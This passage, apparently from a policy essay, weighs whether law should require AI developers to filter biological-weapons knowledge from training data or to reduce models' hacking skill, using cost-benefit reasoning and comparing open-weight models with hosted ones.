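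Whether the law should require filtering depends on how much it costs and how much danger it removes. Suppose filtering adds 1%, or $10 million, to the cost of a $1 billion training run, and biologists lose $90 million worth of help. Suppose also that a biological attack would do $100 billion of harm. Filtering is then worth its total cost of $100 million if it lowers the chance of an attack over the model's life by at least 1 in 1,000. If the law required any measure that cost up to three times its benefit, as a British-style test might, the developer would have to filter if the reduction was at least 1 in 3,000.

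Nobody can estimate those probabilities well, but they differ between kinds of model. An open-weight model has no other lasting protection, so filtering could lower the risk considerably, unless people can already download an equally capable model with the same knowledge. Classifiers and account checks also protect a hosted model, so filtering adds less, and a search tool may restore much of the knowledge that filtering removes. The case for a duty to implement is therefore reasonable for open-weight models but weak for hosted ones. Even for open-weight models, a legislator should allow exceptions, because no one has published proof that filtering works at frontier scale.

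A ban would stop developers from releasing the weights of any model that gives serious help with biological weapons. The ban would not require anyone to know how to remove that ability. Officials would need a test that includes retraining the model, and honest researchers would lose access to some models they could otherwise study and adapt.

### Skill at hacking

Capability reduction works much less well for hacking, because hacking depends so heavily on general programming skill. A duty to adopt any technically feasible safer design could be disastrous if officials took it literally, since it is feasible to train a model on no computer code. Almost any test that considers cost would rule out such a requirement.

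A duty to assess could still produce useful evidence. A regulator could ask for the kind of comparison that Anthropic did not publish for Claude Opus 4.7, though it might have to accept a smaller experiment because a second full training run would be expensive. If several developers found a way to reduce a model's skill at cyberattacks without weakening its skill at cyber defence or ordinary programming, the law could then require it.

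Until then, a regulator worried about hacking has to choose between good safeguards, slower development and no release. Safeguards on a model like Astra protect the public from its hacking skill only until someone publishes an open-weight model that is as skilled. If the four-month estimate is right, maintainers of important software have about that long to find and fix the flaws first, and they need access to the guarded model to do it.
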